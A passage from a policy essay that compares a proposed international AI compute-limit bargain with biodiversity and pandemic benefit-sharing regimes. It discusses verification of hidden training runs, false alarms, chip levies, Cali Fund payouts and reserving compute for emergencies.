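| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 0.9 MW | cooling like a hospital's |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.15 MW | one or two containers |

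At that rate, in about eight months the run would need fewer than the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably find. A state willing to spend a year on the run instead of three months could do it with 8,000 chips today. Better chips would shrink the site further. The sixfold figure is an estimate and may not hold, but even at threefold a year, the run would need only about 3,600 chips after two years.

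The limit may already be too high for the best developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that most Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a rule based only on that number can miss strong models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. At sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress.

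The disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to control AI through its chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure doesn't rule out that Anthropic's most powerful models used more computing power, so the danger depends on how much the most harmful abilities require. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, and a state starting from scratch would probably need more operations.

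Negotiators could set the limit much lower. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They estimate that the run behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so their ban would cover a run of that size. Other proposals allow up to 10²⁷. At sixfold a year, less than four years of progress separates the strictest limit from the loosest. A low limit lasts longer, but inspectors have to watch many more laboratories, including some whose work worries nobody.

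The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft could slow the fall, but inspectors would find it harder to check than a limit on chips, because researchers can develop ideas without using much electricity. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informants.

Another possibility is to limit what models can do. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. Such a limit would cover a capable model even if training it took few operations, but it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Inspectors can also measure pretraining loss only if the developer lets them test the model, so it would not help against a hidden training run.

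### What a mistake costs

Suppose Kenya's ABS officials find three out of four uses of its genetic resources, and each use is worth $1 million in royalties. Kenya collects 75% of what companies owe it, which is annoying but tolerable. The officials can improve gradually and collect a little more each year.

A missed training run cannot be averaged out in this way. If states made ten separate attempts to train a forbidden model and inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each one, they would catch all ten only 35% of the time. A single missed run might be enough to defeat the agreement, since the model's owner could copy it or threaten others with it, and other states might then start building too. Inspectors also have less time. Kenya can still sue a drug company years after it used the sample, but a government that has learned to build a forbidden model keeps that knowledge even if it is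 caught later.

Inspectors can also wrongly flag an honest state. Suppose they monitor 100 states, one of which is cheating, and they catch a cheat 90% of the time and flag an honest state 2% of the time. On average they would flag 0.9 cheats and about two honest states, so fewer than one flag in three would be correct. If the United States stopped paying every state that was flagged, it would mostly punish honest states, and some of them would leave the bargain.

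The power meter has the same difficulty at a larger scale. Kimpson and colleagues allow false alarms at up to 0.1% of honest sites. If inspectors ran a fresh test each day at 1,000 honest data centres, they could expect about one false alarm a day. An alarm should therefore lead to a visit before anyone stops a payment. ABS officials can worry less about false accusations because a company with a permit can usually show it, whereas an honest state accused of hiding a data centre has no similar document to produce.

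A violation may go unpunished even when inspectors correctly identify it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors can report a violation, but governments have to punish it. After inspectors found in 2021 that Syria had broken the chemical weapons ban, Syria lost some of its privileges, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures at the UN Security Council. An AI bargain has one advantage, because the payer can stop the benefits without asking the Security Council.

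### Checking the payer

Kenya would also need to know whether the United States was keeping its side. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had thorough checks on only one party. Iran limited its nuclear programme and let inspectors in, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was in compliance. Iran then began to do less than it had promised.

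Detecting that withdrawal required no inspector because the American government announced it. A payer can also fall short without saying so, and how easily a recipient would notice depends on the benefit.

Money is the easiest benefit for Kenya to check, because it can look at its bank account. Kenya can also count chips and test their speed, but it may not be able to tell whether somebody abroad can switch them off. Aarne and Petrie warn that flaws planted in a security processor might let one bloc of countries restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. As a possible remedy, they suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if the processors disagree. A country in neither bloc, such as Kenya, could trust the device as long as it trusted the two blocs not to conspire.

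Hosted access is harder to check because the model stays on the supplier's computers. The supplier could quietly give Kenyan hospitals a weaker version, perhaps to save money. Kenya could write a secret test and send the questions through both its official account and an ordinary commercial account in another country. If the full model gets 80% right and the weaker one 75%, Kenya would need about 1,100 questions on each account to have a good chance of noticing. To notice a drop of a single percentage point, it would need more than 25,000. A government should be able to afford even the larger test, but Kenya would have to mix the questions with normal traffic so that the supplier couldn't recognise them and use the full model only for those.

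A test of that kind would not show Kenya what it was not getting. If the United States had promised access to its best models, an American company could keep a stronger one for its own use, and Kenya could not compare it with the models it received. Stafford and Trager's laggard has the same problem when it cannot see the leader's discoveries.

Outside evaluators might help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power and says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as those on computing power. Under a bargain, evaluators like these could confirm that Kenya is being offered the model it was promised, and Dean and Larsen's logs could show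 how much computing power went to Kenyan users. Kenya would want a say in choosing the evaluators, since otherwise the supplier would pick its own examiners.

This part of an AI bargain resembles ABS quite closely. A provider often has the right to examine the drug company's accounts, because it cannot see the sales itself. Kenya could ask for a similar right to check the AI access it was promised, which would be easier to use if the contract specified a countable amount, such as a number of chip-hours a month.

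### How good the monitoring has to be

Optimists accept that inspectors will miss things, but think they can catch cheating on a scale that matters. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, because frontier AI still takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Combining weak methods also improves detection. If satellites, power records, supplier lists and informants each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have an 87% chance of exposing it. The chances are probably not fully independent, since a state that hides its chips well will evade several methods at once.

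Monitoring only has to make cheating a bad bet, and in Stafford and Trager's model it is sometimes one even without monitoring. Let G be what a state expects to gain from a secret programme that nobody finds, L what it loses if inspectors find it, and d the chance that they do. If a discovered programme brings no gain, the state does better to comply when

d > G / (G + L)

Suppose the state in the earlier example, whose programme was worth $8 billion after costs, would lose $24 billion in benefits and sanctions if caught. A detection rate above 25% would be enough to deter it. But if success were worth ten times as much, the gain after costs would rise to $188 billion, and inspectors would need to catch the state 89% of the time. The optimists are therefore more convincing about states for which AI is a useful industry than about states that expect it to decide their future.

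The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a different case in Plan A, its proposal for slowing AI development. It argues that a secret project matters less if monitored ones stay well ahead of it. The supplement *additional research for plan a* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project's computing power, before accounting for the chance of detection. Known data centres would still have more than ten times as much. This argument depends on monitored projects continuing to advance, so it would not support a complete halt. It is also weaker if dangerous abilities need much less computing power than expected, a possibility that worried readers of Anthropic's disclosure.

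Wasil is optimistic for another reason. He says nobody should expect perfect compliance, but an agreement can be worth having if it gives researchers a few decades, or even one, to learn how to build advanced AI safely. With the threshold falling sixfold a year, today's methods of finding hidden sites would stop working within a decade. Koopmanschap and Barten expect factory tracking to remain effective for longer, because inspectors would not need to search for chips they had followed from the start. Chips sold before the agreement began would be the most likely to escape tracking, and there will be more of them the longer governments wait.

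## Lessons that carry over: collecting and paying out benefits

Even if inspectors could check everything an AI agreement required of Kenya, someone would still have to find the money or computing power promised in return and deliver it every year. ABS negotiators have long experience with this problem, much of it discouraging.

In a simple ABS contract, the drug company pays a royalty directly to Kenya, so the benefit is collected and paid out in one step. An AI bargain would need two steps, because the money would come from companies or taxpayers who have bought nothing from Kenya. The Cali Fund, the influenza framework and the planned pandemic system also have separate rules for collecting money and paying it out, so they are more useful models than the royalty contract.

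### What voluntary payment brought in

The Cali Fund asks large companies that profit from gene sequences to contribute 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, but contributions are voluntary. Its designers said it could raise $1 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, cites a 2024 analysis for the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) that put the range at $1 billion to $10 billion.

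The Cali Fund received its first payment in November 2025, nine months after its launch. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reported that the payment was $1,000 and that the British government called it a "major milestone". By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, from Prozomix and TierraViva AI in Britain and E-BIOM in Belgium. Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571.

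Dwyer obtained emails in which British officials tried to recruit bigger contributors before the launch. They asked whether AstraZeneca would be a "frontrunner", and the company replied that it was still working out its position. GSK was waiting for clarification on several points. Dwyer estimates that at the suggested rates, AstraZeneca would pay $54 million to $88 million a year and GSK $41 million to $46 million. Together, they would pay at least 13,000 times as much in one year as the fund has received in total.

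Companies had several reasons to hold back. Juliette Landry, of the Paris think tank IDDRI, says in the Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das, of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, said no country had a law that encouraged payment or was discussing one. Some companies wanted to know how the fund would spend the money. Others feared paying twice, once to the fund and again to a country that did not accept the fund's certificate. The drug industry's international association said the scheme overlapped with existing law and rested on wrong assumptions about how companies use sequence data. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics who was involved in the negotiations, told Dwyer that industry bodies were probably behind much of the hesitation, because they did not want anyone to set a precedent.

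Some of these complaints are reasonable, but they do not explain why the drug industry has paid $350 million under the influenza framework. Under that framework, a manufacturer that uses the WHO's laboratory network owes a contribution, whereas it can download a sequence without ever having paid the Cali Fund.

Governments had a chance to change this in October 2026, when the Convention's members met in Yerevan, Armenia. According to Third World Network, the 2024 decision had left that meeting to adopt further payment rules. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. The conference president's text on sequence data, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the two rates as suggestions and leaves the harder questions to a new working group, including whether companies should pay on particular products instead of on their whole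 business, and what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence data. The group would report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028.

The president's text also supports a trial in which companies that pay receive an annual certificate. National ABS laws stay in force, so a company with a certificate could still be charged again under those laws until governments agree to recognise the certificate. The text only invites governments to say what recognition would require.

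An AI fund that relied on pledges would probably do no better than the Cali Fund. A laboratory that gives up 0.1% of its revenue has slightly less to spend on chips than a rival that gives nothing, and the leading laboratories watch each other more closely than cosmetics companies do. A compulsory levy on developers would at least need fewer laws than a compulsory Cali Fund, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. But each government would want the other to pass its law first, and the United States has stayed outside the Convention for more than thirty years.

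The lesson applies less when a frontier state pays out of its own budget. A drug company gets nothing extra for contributing to the Cali Fund, while the United States would be paying for restraint that it wanted. The United States would still prefer somebody else to pay, since Kenya's restraint protects China too. The ozone fund deals with this by charging richer members set shares. Governments also give larger amounts than companies do. CBD's closing press release from Yerevan, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from governments, development banks and others. Even so, Carbon Brief notes that developed countries missed their target of $20 billion a year by 2025, and delegates complained that environmental funding for 2026 to 2030 had fallen by 27%. A state that gives up a capability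 in return for money another country's parliament must approve therefore takes a real risk of not being paid in full.

### An event that a company cannot hide

If payment is compulsory, officials must be able to tell when it is due. For vaccines, Love proposes collecting payment when governments authorise or buy the product. Most governments do not approve AI models before developers sell them, so an AI fund would have to tie payment to some other event.

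| Event | Who can see it | How a payer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of an advanced chip | a handful of sellers, and export officials | buy from a maker outside the agreement |
| Licence or grid connection for a data centre | the host government | build in another country |
| Revenue from AI services | tax authorities | bundle AI with other products, or keep the model for internal use |
| Profit | tax authorities | make no profit |
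| Sale to a government | the buyer | sell only to private customers |

Profit is the easiest of these to rule out. The Cali Fund's rates on profit and revenue produce the same payment at a 10% profit margin. A company with a lower margin pays less if it chooses profit, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer that took in $30 billion and spent $35 billion would owe $30 million on revenue and zero on profit. Many developers spend heavily on the next model, so a fund that offered them the choice might collect very little during the years of fastest progress.

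Chip sales look like a better place to collect. If members charged 1% on every advanced chip, a $30,000 chip would cost $300 more, and a million sales would raise $300 million. The charge would hardly slow research, since it would add at most $1.4 million to a $140 million training run. It would also be due before the chip earned any revenue, so recipients would not have to wait for a successful product as ABS providers do. Inspectors tracking new chips from the factory would need the same sales records.

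A levy on new sales would miss the 20 million or so frontier chips already in use. The fund could instead charge their owners every year, which would raise about $1 billion a year at $50 a chip. But an annual charge gives owners a reason to leave chips off the register, and inspectors want them on it. The temptation would be small at $50 a chip but not at $5,000, because a chip rented out at $2 an hour can earn about $17,500 a year.

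American, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies control most of the steps in making advanced chips, so those four governments could collect nearly all the money from a chip levy. China makes few such chips now but is trying hard to make more, and if it stayed out, the levy would slightly favour Chinese suppliers. The levy would also fall on hospitals and weapons laboratories alike. This is tolerable if the aim is to raise money, but the limits on training would then have to deal with dangerous uses.

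Kenya could try to collect the money itself by taxing the AI services that American companies sell to Kenyans. It has taxed foreign digital services since 2021, so it would not need a new kind of law. But the United States could retaliate. Canada dropped its own digital services tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. If Canada gave way, Kenya could not expect to hold out alone on a special tax for AI. Love's rule for vaccines would also be weak if a small country adopted it alone, because a company could give up that market. In an AI agreement, the United States would have to accept the levy as part of the bargain, which it might do if the money bought restraint that it cared about.

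### Who receives what

The Yerevan text also contains an interim formula for sharing out the Cali Fund. The fund's steering committee can use the formula before the next conference only if contributions reach $150 million.

Half of the money would go to governments of developing countries and countries in transition to market economies. Of that half, 20% would be split equally, 10% would be divided by national income, with poorer countries getting more, and 70% would be divided by a biodiversity index that the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, already uses. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, 90% of it in the developing and transition countries. If the fund held $150 million and 140 countries qualified, each government would get about $107,000 from the equal split alone.

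*From global biodiversity commitments to local action* explains that the 2024 rules had also made the geographic origin of genetic resources a criterion. The interim formula omits it, so nobody has to trace a sequence to a country before paying that country. The formula uses only published figures.

An AI fund could use a formula like this to divide the money it gives poorer countries according to need or in thanks for their consent to the rules. If it had $1 billion and split a fifth of it equally among 140 countries, each would get about $1.4 million, enough to pay some officials and train others. The formula could not set payments for states that might build a dangerous model, since no published index measures a state's chance of success. Using the number of advanced chips in a country as a rough measure would reward governments for buying more, unless the count came from before the talks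 began, as with the ozone fund's factories.

Payments for restraint also need their own trigger, because a sale of chips in Texas doesn't show whether Kenya has complied. The fund could pay when inspectors certify compliance, or pay on a fixed date unless inspectors have confirmed a violation. The second rule is safer for Kenya. A payer that dislikes Kenya's vote at the United Nations cannot hold up the money by delaying an inspection, and a false alarm does not stop payments to a compliant state while inspectors investigate. This rule costs the payer little if instalments are small and frequent.

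Before 2028, the fund cannot pay out money unless it has received $150 million, and in October it held $7,085. Companies say they will not contribute until they know how the fund will use their money, but the fund cannot show them until it starts making payments. The threshold prevents payments too small to be useful, since $7,085 divided among 140 countries would be about $50 each. An AI fund could avoid this problem if frontier states put in the first few years' money themselves and paid some of it out at once.

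### Contracts signed before the emergency

Money is of limited use when everyone wants to buy the same thing at once. Rich countries ordered COVID-19 vaccines early, so poor countries with grants to buy them still had to wait. To avoid this problem, manufacturers under the influenza framework sign contracts for doses before a pandemic starts.

Under the framework's standard contract, a company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six options. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it is produced, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO to buy at affordable prices. Two matching options for antiviral drugs specify a number of treatments instead of a percentage. The last two options concern licences that let manufacturers in developing countries make the products. A footnote allows the WHO to accept as little as 5% of a company's vaccine or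 ask for as much as 20%.

Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement built on this. Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with the WHO. Each is meant to set aside a fifth of its production. It would have to donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices, though it has some flexibility over the reserved part.

In both systems the obligation is a percentage of real-time production, meaning output as it leaves the factory. This is a clever choice because nobody knows in advance which vaccine will work or how much of it a company can make, so a promise of ten million doses might turn out to be far too large or too small. A percentage adjusts to actual output. It also gives the WHO doses in the first week instead of after the company has filled its other orders.

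An AI agreement could reserve computing power and model access in much the same way. Suppose a new model makes it easy to find flaws in common software, and criminals use it against hospitals and power companies in many countries. Every government would want the best defensive models, and the computing power to run them, in the same week. Suppliers might be too busy with customers at home to help a country without an advance contract.

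Reserving a tenth of 1% of the world's 20 million frontier chips would set aside about 20,000. Keeping them idle would cost their owners around $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The owners could instead rent them out in normal times, on terms that let them interrupt customers in an emergency. Thirty days of emergency use would then cost about $29 million. Compute is easier to reserve than vaccine in this respect, because the capacity exists before the emergency and a data centre can switch it to new work within hours.

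The chips should stay where they are, with recipients using them through an account. Twenty thousand of them in one place could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months, but they would be of little use for that if they were spread over a hundred countries and limited to running approved models. The agreement could also give each member's cyber-defence agency access to models that developers consider too dangerous for general release, as long as the agency accepted the developer's security checks. Agencies should get their accounts and practise using them before an attack, since a government that first logs in during one will lose days.

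Having someone who can declare the emergency seems more important than the percentage. For a pandemic, the WHO's director-general decides with the advice of a committee, under regulations that nearly every country has accepted. Nobody has that role for AI, and a company that could decide when its own promise came due would be under pressure to wait.

The host government also has to let the benefit leave the country. In the spring of 2021 India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccine as its own cases surged. COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries, lost most of the doses it had expected from an Indian manufacturer, even though the manufacturer was willing to honour its orders. The US government might likewise tell an American data centre owner to serve American agencies first, even if the owner was willing to honour a reservation. A contract with the company doesn't solve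 this, so governments would have to promise not to interfere. The agreement might also spread the reserved capacity over several countries in both blocs.

### The price of leaving benefits for later

Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement without its annex on pathogens, intending to finish the annex by the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but they missed that deadline. After another round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced a new target, the assembly of May 2027. The WHO will elect a new director-general that month, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, thinks the campaign will inevitably affect the talks.

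Ramakrishnan reports that negotiators still disagreed after the September round about which pathogens the system should cover. They had accepted using both a list and criteria for new pathogens. Most developed countries wanted the definition to say "including", which leaves it open. Many developing countries wanted "comprised of", so that they would know exactly what they had to hand over. Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause an epidemic but not a pandemic, and were unwilling to commit to sharing vaccines at that earlier stage.

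Negotiators widely agreed that a country would detect a pathogen, assess the risk, tell the WHO, and then share samples and sequences through approved laboratories and databases, with a permanent identifier on each. They had not agreed to make any of this a legal duty. Many governments, especially developed ones, proposed that countries notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the European Union worried that a country might find a dangerous pathogen and not report it because nobody was ill yet. Others replied that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations where they threaten no one, and that a country should assess the risk before it reports. Several developing countries refused to accept a duty to share until the other side accepted contracts for users and benefits at the start of an outbreak.

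Governments left the annex for later because they had already spent more than three years on the main text, and insisting on settling everything together might have meant no agreement in 2025. But it matters who loses while the talks go on. The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is complete, so rich countries wait for their guaranteed samples as long as poor countries wait for their vaccines. Companies lose nothing from delay over the Cali Fund, because the databases stay open to them while governments discuss the payment rules for another two years.

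Kenya would be in the second position if an AI agreement imposed a duty of restraint from signature but left the benefits to a later annex. If the United States owed $100 million a year once the annex was ready, each year of unfinished talks would save it $100 million while Kenya went on refraining. Mexico had a similar experience in the 1960s, when the nuclear powers got a precise ban on weapons and the other states got a loosely worded promise of cooperation.

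Holding everything back until the benefits are settled, as the Pandemic Agreement does, protects the weaker side but may be too slow for AI. Two years is a long time when the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to about a sixth each year. Negotiators could instead write a modest payment into the main text, to start on the same day as the restraint and continue until an annex replaced it. If the payment rose every six months, the payer would have a reason to finish the annex. The recipient might then stall, so the increases would have to stop at some point. This assumes the two sides can agree on an interim figure, but agreeing on one number for a short period is easier than agreeing on a whole permanent system.

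### Simple rules and open laboratories

Before the 2024 conference, Amber Hartman Scholz, of a German collection of microbes and cell cultures, and Michael Halewood, who works on policy for seed banks, were among the researchers who argued in *Science* for a break with the old approach to ABS. In *Researchers caution that biodiversity benefit-sharing needs a radically new approach*, Wight reports Halewood's view that the existing systems had largely failed, partly because officials tried to regulate each act of access and use separately and got bogged down in paperwork, and because users could easily get their material from a source with no rules. He wanted a system for sequence data that would be "coordinated, simple, universally applicable, and unavoidable".

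The Cali Fund followed the first half of this advice but not the second. A company can work out its contribution from its annual accounts in a few minutes, whatever sequences it used, but it can also choose not to pay. The influenza framework is almost the reverse. Its contracts are detailed, but a manufacturer must accept one to get the viruses, and the framework has raised far more money.

An AI levy collected from a few chip sellers at one rate would be simple and hard to avoid, but it would get harder to keep simple as negotiations went on. Universities will ask for an exemption, then small companies, then companies that build AI for medicine, and every exemption gives other buyers a reason to describe themselves in the same terms. A list of sectors, which the Cali Fund uses, would cause similar trouble for AI because it would be unclear, for example, whether a bank that trains its own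 model is an AI company. A threshold based on the number of chips avoids that question, although a large buyer could split its orders among subsidiaries unless the rule counted them together.

Drug companies object that payment rules slow research. According to Dwyer, their international association warned at the start of the 2024 conference of "regulatory and financial barriers that would stifle innovation". GSK told British officials that a charge based on revenue could hinder the development of new medicines and vaccines. It preferred that organisations using the open databases pay a subscription based on their size.

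The consultancy ICF had studied these options for the British government, comparing a compulsory levy, a flat fee and a subscription. ICF expected all three to do some harm to innovation, and a levy on profits to do the least. Such a levy would have raised nearly £64 million a year from large British companies that depend on sequence data. The study is not conclusive, and a levy on profits has the drawback for AI already discussed. But the findings don't support the idea that charging for access to databases is better for science.

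The best reply to the companies is to concede that conditions on access slow research, because a scientist has to negotiate before starting work. Love, a critic of the drug industry, makes the same point about sharing information in an outbreak. But a payment due later, when the company sells something, does not delay any experiment. The companies' other objection is cost, and 0.1% of revenue is not much. Developing countries have replied more bluntly by refusing to accept a duty to share without early benefits, which could leave researchers without the samples.

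The objection that benefit-sharing rules slow research applies only partly to AI, because a nonproliferation agreement is supposed to slow some research. A developer who wants to train a model above the limit should need permission, but nobody else should. A hospital in Kenya, for example, should not need a permit to use a translation model just because the same agreement raises money through a levy on chips. If the limit and the levy are separate rules, governments can change the levy rate without reopening the question of what is dangerous.

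Royalties that depend on proof of use are the feature least worth copying. Officials can seldom trace a gene sequence through databases and models to a product. An AI bargain would leave even less to trace, because no accountant could work out how much of an American company's income came from Kenya's decision not to build a model. Requiring consent for each transaction would also work badly in an AI bargain, except where a country supplies something rare and identifiable, such as a set of medical scans, and can ask for payment on delivery.

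The Yerevan working group may bring some of these difficulties back into the Cali Fund. A charge on particular products would answer the industry's complaint that the present rates apply to sales that owe nothing to sequence data, but someone would have to decide which products are based on that data. Under the present rule, a company with $40 billion in revenue would pay $40 million at 0.1%. If it could show that only a tenth of its sales came from products based on sequence data, it would pay $4 million at the same rate. To collect the original sum, the fund would have to charge 1% on those products, and the company would then save ten times as much for each product it got excluded.
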